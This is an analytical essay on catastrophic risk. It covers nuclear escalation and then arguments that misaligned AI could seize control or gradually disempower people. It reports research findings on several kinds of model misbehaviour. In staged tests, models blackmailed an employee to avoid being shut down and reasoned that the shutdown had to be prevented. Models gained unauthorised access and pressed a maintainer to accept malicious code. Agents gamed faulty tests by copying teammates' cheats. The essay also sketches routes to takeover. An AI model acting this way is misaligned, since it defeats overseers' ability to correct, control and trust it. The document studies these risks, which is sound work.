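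The best-known test was Proud Prophet, a war game that began on 13 June 1983 and simulated the top level of American command in real time, with fighting in several parts of the world. Its strategies ranged from demonstration shots and limited nuclear war to attacks meant to kill the enemy's leaders. When the players followed the doctrine of the day, the result was 500 million deaths, according to Jones (2026). General Hyten later said that Global Thunder, StratCom's annual exercise, "ends the same way every time," with global nuclear war.

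Both results deserve some caution. Proud Prophet was a single game based on plans from 1983. Global Thunder gives nuclear forces practice, and most of them would get none from a scenario in which everyone stopped after one strike.

Players in war games have also shown a good deal of restraint. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records of 26 games played between 1958 and 1972 to study why senior American officials chose not to launch nuclear attacks. Players mentioned the fear of retaliation in 12 games, the lack of any practical use for the weapons in nine, damage to their country's reputation in eight, and ethics in only three. The designers of one game tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks.

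Ludvik (2019) accepts much of this in *Article Review 120* but finds about a quarter of the classifications debatable. He also notes that the scenarios are often obscure. One is described only as a "Poland crisis", and if NATO was merely watching Soviet troops put down a revolt, it is no surprise that nobody used a nuclear weapon. Players also know that nobody will really die. But the senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s, which suggests that polls and student experiments may overstate leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons.

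These findings are compatible with Proud Prophet because the two kinds of game involve different decisions. Pauly's records mostly show people deciding not to use nuclear weapons at all. They provide little evidence about whether the same people would stop after their own country had been hit, and there are no real cases to study, because no country has ever answered a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

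Public discussion may make escalation look more certain than it is. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, complained that commentators on the war in Ukraine often listed the reasons why it might turn nuclear and left out the reasons for restraint. The complaint is fair, though a list of reasons for restraint doesn't show that they would prevail. Whether they would may depend largely on who is in charge. According to H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), Pauly and Rose McDermott have argued that people still have choices in a nuclear crisis despite the role of chance, and that these choices fall heavily on individual leaders. If so, whether a first strike leads to total war depends as much on the leader of the country attacked as on the leader who ordered it.

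### How many people would die

In the Princeton simulation, 34.1 million people die and 57.4 million are injured within the first few hours. These figures count only casualties from the immediate effects of the explosions, not deaths from fallout (the radioactive material that drifts down afterwards) or other long-term causes.

Fallout could kill millions of people even if neither side aimed at cities. Glaser cites a 2001 calculation by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that an attack on the Kozelsk missile field, about 150 miles from Moscow, would kill several million people in the region. The simulation estimates only 3.4 million dead *and injured* for the whole phase of attacks on nuclear forces, so it probably greatly understates the casualties from a "limited" attack on missile silos.

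Nuclear winter could kill far more people than the attacks themselves. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, harvests would fail, and people would starve even in countries that were not hit. Energy Skeptic's blog post *The nuclear bomb is back* says that recent research puts the possible deaths at 5 billion or more, nearly 150 times the immediate deaths in the Princeton simulation. This figure is second-hand and the least secure one here. Any such estimate depends on how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise, and whether countries would share food.

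Even 5 billion deaths would leave roughly 3 billion people alive, so none of these figures shows that a total nuclear war would cause human extinction.

### What a crisis does to the argument

The argument that one person could not bring about total nuclear war is strongest when there is no crisis. Officers who received an unexpected order to destroy Russia would be baffled and might well stall. Lewis and Tertrais had that kind of order in mind when they raised the possibility of refusal.

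People who hold this view expect much less resistance in other circumstances. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, accept that military discipline means an order would be followed "in the vast majority of cases". They add that where one person holds the authority, even a completely irrational order might be followed during a crisis. By then an order to launch no longer looks strange, because the bombers may be loaded and the submarines ready to fire, and the crews have spent days hearing about the enemy's threats.

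The same crisis makes the other side more likely to fire back. Blair (2014) argued that during the Cold War neither superpower could risk waiting out an attack, because a few well-aimed weapons could have killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. A government in that position has a strong reason to launch everything at the first sign of an attack. Russia and the United States may have sturdier communications now, but a leader who expects to be cut off within minutes will feel the same pressure to launch.

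A crisis can therefore produce a common-cause failure, because it makes subordinates more likely to obey a launch order and the enemy more likely to reply with everything. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that on a quiet day the order has a 50% chance of getting through, and the enemy then has a 50% chance of replying with everything. The chance of total war is 25%. If a crisis raises each of those chances to 90%, the chance of total war rises to about 80%.

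A leader could also create a crisis instead of waiting for one. A president could make threats, move forces and raise the alert level for weeks, then give the order once it no longer seemed absurd. This would still be one person's deliberate war, though the delay would give advisers, Congress and the Cabinet more time to object.

Lewis and Tertrais do not trust the chain of command to deal with a reckless president. They want Congress to require the president to consult at least the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs before any use of nuclear weapons, and especially before a first strike. They see little downside, having found no evidence that adversaries take a country less seriously because its leaders must decide together. But the requirement would apply only "time and circumstances permitting", and the advisers would have no veto, so a president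 set on war could consult them and still give the order.

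## The view that a misaligned AI could seize control

A president who orders a nuclear strike needs officers to carry it out. An AI system that seized control would also depend on people, but mostly on their having built and released it earlier and failed to correct it in time. People who hold this view think the catastrophe could happen even if everyone involved wanted a good outcome.

The three best-known versions of the argument differ mainly in how certain their conclusions are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises and puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are close to certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence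 (an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task). *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, is a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research. The AI takes over in one of the scenario's two endings.

All three describe much the same pathway. Training gives an AI aims that nobody intended, and power would help it pursue them. Companies deploy it widely and use it to speed up AI research. People fail to correct the problem before they lose the ability to do so.

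### Aims that nobody chose

At the start, developers train a model and testers check it. Developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model does well on tasks they can measure, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Carlsmith worries that this process finds systems that perform well but whose objectives nobody directly controls or understands. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet produced people who buy artificial sweeteners.

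The best-known evidence comes from the "agentic misalignment" tests that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas and gave them a goal and the ability to act, for example by sending emails. In one scenario, the model's goal was to serve American interests. An employee called Kyle was about to wipe the model, which could read emails revealing that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Anthropic's announcement *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for its own Claude Opus 4.

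The 96% figure comes from staged situations that gave models a strong goal and an obvious unethical way to achieve it, so it does not measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The tests do show that models behaved unethically even though developers had trained them to behave well.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the bad behaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, so it didn't teach the model how to behave when it could act for itself. In the unfamiliar scenario, the model seemed to treat its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and to behave as AIs in stories often do. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

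They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
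| Similar situations, with answers that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of those (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. Its examples are much less like the test than the others are, so the model apparently learned something more general than how to pass it. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

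Training directly on the test situations reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This view fits the May results, in which some training carried over to new situations and some didn't.

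There is good evidence that training can leave a model with behaviour its developers didn't intend. The takeover pathway requires a stable aim that the model would pursue from one situation to the next, and it is much less clear that training produces one.

### Why almost any aim makes power useful

Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that a capable AI that plans ahead will usually have reasons to gain and keep power, whatever its goals. It doesn't have to hate people, and nobody has to give it a desire for power. For example, an AI trying to raise a company's profits and an AI trying to prove theorems would both do better with more money and computers, and both would stop making progress if somebody switched them off.

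He contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would try to stop people from fixing the problem.

The blackmail tests provide some direct evidence of this reasoning. In one transcript from Kutasov and colleagues, the model wrote that being shut down would end its ability to serve American interests, so it had to prevent the shutdown. After training on the advice examples, the model considered the same facts but decided to accept the shutdown because it considered the company's decision legitimate. Models can reason this way, and training can at least sometimes stop them from acting on it.

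The hypothesis also depends on an AI having long-term goals. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task has little use for money next year. Neither the blackmail tests nor the later training experiments show a model seeking lasting power outside a staged test, so this step is supported mostly by argument.

### Deploying it anyway

Next, companies have to release a flawed system, customers have to adopt it, and regulators have to allow it. Carlsmith's premise is that a safe system would be much harder to build than a flawed one that still looks attractive, though not necessarily impossible. The flawed system might make a lot of money while managers overrate their ability to control it, or it might appear better aligned than it is. He gave this premise a probability of only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems and because companies would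 worry about lawsuits and public anger.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report that these actions included using false identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

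Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both alignment problems in documents about earlier models. This is decent evidence for Carlsmith's premise, because the company knew about the problems and kept building and using models that had them. Anthropic has also published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

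The incidents are weaker evidence for his next premise, that deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. These models pursued a task too single-mindedly in tests with the safeguards off, and no one has reported that they caused damage anywhere near that amount.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, a company can use each model to build a better one sooner. This will happen only if the company's leaders choose it and their rivals and governments let it continue. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require this process to be fast, and Carlsmith puts less weight on it than many writers do. *AI 2027* relies on it heavily. In that scenario, AI assistants speed up the company's progress on algorithms by 50% by early 2026, and in March 2027 the company has an AI that codes better than its best engineers.

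In December 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a new model that predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected a smaller speed-up from partly automated research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this speed-up has been large after all. METR is an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

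METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the increase were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

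Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. But people still lead the work, and METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

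Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In August the company had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report described a true figure above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

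A separate estimate supports the same view, though it measures something else. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

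The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the current pace several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems.) The comparison is rough because the scenario tracks progress on algorithms, while METR tracks the resulting test scores.

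METR's result supports this step better than any experiment supports the others, but a steady doubling would become a runaway only if each improvement increased the speed-up further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks, among other things. The result also provides no evidence about the models' goals. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

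### Would people correct it in time?

The speed of AI progress matters mainly because fixing problems takes time. If progress becomes twice as fast, a fix that takes six months to find and test will be ready only after AI has advanced as much as it used to in a year.

Company staff, executives, regulators and governments could step in, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about them. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will cause increasingly serious harm, such as stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people will contain each case and respond with recalls, laws and new standards. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and fewer states have the bomb today than he would have predicted in 1950. But he also describes how this could fail. Capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to learn from the early incidents. If safer methods make a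 system more expensive or less capable, cautious companies will fall behind reckless ones. And some systems might behave well for years because resisting people wasn't yet worth the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that practice on weaker systems won't be enough. In their view, people get many chances to find and fix flaws in an AI that can't take over, but the first AI that can will be a new kind of test, with no second attempt if they fail. Whether they are right depends on how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Kutasov and colleagues got mixed results when they tested how well lessons carry over from one situation to another, but they didn't test the step from weak models to very strong ones.

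In *AI 2027*, a small committee from the company and the government sees evidence that the newest AI is misaligned while there is still time to act. The committee must choose between slowing down and keeping the lead over China, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

So far, developers have corrected many of the flaws they found. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked alone on ten types of alignment failure, searching the literature, proposing methods and training other models. Claude improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. This helps with the speed problem, because AI that accelerates research can accelerate safety research too. But the experiment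 measured success with public tests, and better scores don't always mean better behaviour elsewhere.

People also have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Lindsey is concerned that noticing problems is getting harder, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

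In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence from 2026 too. Competition could make several safeguards fail at once, because a company in a hurry may test less, release sooner and put off repairs.

### From damage to disempowerment

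An AI that permanently controls what happens to humanity would be far worse than one that causes a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith put the chance of going from that level of damage to permanent control at 40%, even if every earlier step had gone wrong.

He lists what could help a system get that far, including more computing power, money, hacking, automated factories, influence over people and, ultimately, weapons. Each has limits. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, laboratory experiments take time, and people would defend themselves with their own AI systems. A system that outperforms the best individual expert may still not outperform a large organisation with good technology. But the AI might be harder to deter than a nuclear state, because mutual deterrence requires a "return address" and software with copies in many places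 may not have one.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They point out that anyone can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess computer without being able to predict a single move. This is a good reply to people who demand the exact plan. But chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI would start with whatever access its owners had given it. The analogy doesn't show how much skill an AI would need to make up for limited access.

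Nobody has direct evidence for this step. It would also take human cooperation at first, since people would have to run the power stations and repair the machines until robots could. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, people give factories and robots to the AI because it is useful, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030. Carlsmith's argument requires only that people lose control permanently, not that anyone dies, so the physical obstacles to extinction are a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than for him.

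### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or hacking. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running total |
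|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
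| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He was also unsure of these numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for each premise.

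As of late 2026, the first two premises look considerably more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Companies are competing to build systems that plan and act on their own, and METR's findings suggest that these systems already do valuable research. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged raises the overall probability to about 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls one way such calculations can go wrong the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost anything looks unlikely if someone splits it into enough stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by listing six stages he would have to get through and giving each roughly even odds, but Trump won the nomination.

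One problem is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who had survived five of Silver's stages would have been a strong favourite in the sixth. People are also reluctant to use very high probabilities. Six premises at 80% give a combined probability of 26%, while six at 95% give 74%. The event may also happen by a route that skips one of the stages.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems in the report. He accepted that the last one makes his total a lower bound, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. To test the others, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this is weak reassurance, because he already had the longer version in mind. The number of premises is also arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for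 Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground but adds the precondition that some systems know they are AIs and know whether they are in training.

His better reply is that using fewer premises has its own bias, because one broad premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong. Some events do depend on many conditions, and a flaw in one way of estimating doesn't show that another is better.

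Yudkowsky's objection is strongest at the step from a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment. That step assumes that alignment has turned out to be hard, companies have deployed the systems anyway, and people have failed to prevent enormous harm. Carlsmith wrote that things would be "looking dire" at that point, but he gave people a 60% chance of keeping control. Yudkowsky and Soares would give them almost no chance. They assume a superintelligence, while Carlsmith's premises also cover much weaker systems that people might be able to contain.

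## The view that control could be lost gradually

Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about AI systems that take power from people who want to keep it, but other researchers worry more that people will give it away, a process called gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and households would hand work and decisions to AI because it was better or cheaper, until people had little influence over the institutions they live under. Nobody would have to decide to cause a catastrophe, and it might not happen on any particular day.

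### Two early versions

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it will improve work on easily measured goals faster than work on the others.

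Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first the AI helps officers catch more burglars. Later, the easiest way to improve the figures may be to discourage complaints and hide failures. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, but eventually choosing measures would become too complicated for them, and they would hand that to AI as well. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People would be getting richer for a while, and experts would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

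His essay also describes a sudden loss of control, which he calls a "bang". Some AI systems might seek influence and behave well only as long as doing so gains them more of it. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then disrupt some automated systems, causing others to fail, and the influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating. This is closer to a takeover, but it depends on years of delegation that leave people unable to manage without automation. Both versions assume that developers have failed to build AI that tries to do what people intend.

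Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts less weight on the aims of any one system. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which management software helps companies make decisions faster, and companies that keep their human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, but eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive. Critch tells the story several times, with the same ending each time. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up.

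Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its human managers would achieve little if its rivals took its customers.

Competition alone doesn't produce Critch's ending, because an automated company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could trade as quickly as any other without using up the air those shareholders breathe. The companies' AI must also have flawed aims, as it does in his story, or each company must do too little of the damage to have a reason to stop.

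### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned stories like these into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions have always needed people to function. AI could weaken both people's influence and the institutions' need for them, even if every system did what its owner asked.

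About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, a share that has been fairly stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies supply coffee because people want it, and people can pay for it because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be few other jobs to move to. People would then earn less, and companies would have less reason to supply what they want.

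Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control ends similarly, with people jobless and unable to afford to live. Generous benefits would prevent that outcome, but people would still have no say in how the economy runs.

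The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in later models' training data. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, people did much of the spreading, and companies now adjust their models to prevent it.

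States need taxes, soldiers, officials and the willingness of most people to obey the law. This has given governments a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them, and even a dictator needs police officers who will do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely off oil or similar income and tend to depend less on their citizens. This is decent evidence that revenue matters, but other things matter too. Norway has a lot of oil money and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its people heavily.

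### A worked example

Imagine a democracy that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and 20% from taxes on company profits. It has 50,000 police officers. Over 25 years, the following people make decisions that are sensible given their own positions.

| Who decides | What they do | Why it makes sense to them | What citizens lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Give most office work to AI | Their rivals have already cut costs | The power to strike |
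| The finance minister | Taxes AI profits to pay every adult a benefit | Wages are shrinking and people need money | The state's dependence on their taxes |
| The police chief | Uses AI for surveillance and patrols | Crime falls and the budget is tight | Officers who might refuse an order |
| Senior officials | Let AI draft rules and settle routine cases | The backlog disappears | Rules that they can understand and contest |

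By the end, taxes on people raise 20% of the revenue, taxes on AI companies raise most of the rest, and only 5,000 police officers remain.

Now suppose the government cancels an election. At the start of the period, a strike that stopped half of the taxes people pay would have cut its revenue by at least 40%, but now it would cut it by only 10%. The government also needs far fewer officers to clear the streets, so it has less reason to worry that some would refuse, perhaps because their own families were in the crowd. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how citizens could keep the vote on paper and lose most of what had made it dangerous for the government to ignore them.

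*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same logic inside institutions. Once AI makes decisions quickly, human deliberation looks like an expensive delay, and managers have good reason to remove it.

The finance minister's decision is the most awkward because it was meant to help. Kulveit and colleagues call it "shifting the burden" when people who have lost their economic power ask the state to protect them. This gives the state economic power over them just as the state depends on them less.

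But if the AI in this example obeys the ministers, they still have control, even though most citizens have lost it. The argument needs a further step to show that *humanity* has lost control. Kulveit and colleagues supply one by suggesting that politicians will come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. That is plausible, but politicians who rely on AI advice could still be able to overrule it.

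### What would make it irreversible

To undo the changes, the country would have to retrain officials and police, find people who still knew how to do the work, and keep food and benefits flowing in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues expect the skills to disappear early, because people stop training for jobs they think AI will take. Many people would also oppose the reversal because they lived off the new system. In Critch's third version, citizens ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, but governments can't do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

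Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021), comparing mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. Together, these AI workers would be much more powerful than people, who would have no other way to get the work done. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, would oppose going back, and they could prevent it.

Christiano's essay gives a blunter example, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Taking back control from automated systems would already have been difficult before this point, and afterward it might be impossible.

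A gradual loss of control would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. Lost skills and dependence on benefits would make it difficult to reverse, but societies have recovered from worse. It is much easier to see why the loss would last if AI systems also controlled the police and the army and would not give them up. So even a gradual loss of control seems to depend on force to become permanent.

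### Slow damage and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), separates "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't trust anyone who tries to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The world could probably have survived any one of these problems alone.

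Kasirzadeh describes a society that visibly breaks down, while Kulveit and colleagues worry most that people could lose influence even as public services run well and the economy booms. Evidence that AI makes societies fragile would therefore support her argument but not necessarily theirs.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can become global, but since most of those economies and supply chains recovered, it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

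Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compare this kind of danger to nuclear winter in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They were responding to a May 2023 statement in which hundreds of leading figures in AI put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They think that comparing AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. They see AI as a disruption to global systems, more like the uncertain, complicated chain of effects that would follow a nuclear war.

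Comparing accumulative AI risk to nuclear winter is useful because it draws attention to indirect harm, such as famine in countries that no bomb hit. The comparison is less useful for understanding how the catastrophe begins. Nuclear winter happens only if cities burn, and leaders can prevent that by not firing, but accumulative AI risk has no equivalent moment of decision. The disruptions that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack say have already begun, such as disinformation and polarisation, are also much less severe than failed harvests.

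Critch describes a case that combines the two dangers and leads to a war nobody wanted. Two rival countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In the first version, the machines retaliate automatically. In the second, people are watching the screens, but they follow their orders to retaliate.

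### Evidence from jobs

The economic step is a prediction that employers will need people less, and the labour-market evidence as of late 2026 is mixed. This is little evidence either way, because fewer jobs in work that AI does well would show only that AI can replace some workers, as power looms did. The unusual claim is that people who lose their jobs will find nothing comparable to do, so labour's share of the whole economy will fall towards zero. The best evidence against it is that this share stayed near 60% through a century of new machinery.

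Good wages today wouldn't refute the claim, though. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. If that is right, falling wages would be the clearest warning, but they would come late. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. These measures would probably be more useful than the number of jobs, because people can keep their jobs long after they stop making decisions.

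### Evidence from groups of AI agents

On this view, a system can also go wrong even when its parts mostly work as they should. Vaid (2026) tested a similar idea in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 AI agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

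| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with nothing in the record yet | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
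| The same, after seeing an empty record on the last one | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

The 33% came mostly from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions for teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 did. Nobody intended the rule to encourage cheating, and it looks like a reasonable way to run a project.

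This is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together, but much weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment. The agents were writing short programs, and the experiments didn't measure whether people lost influence over anything. About 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

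Warnings also slowed the cheating. In the large networks, it reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Timing made a big difference. In one team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record labeled it as accepted by the system. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

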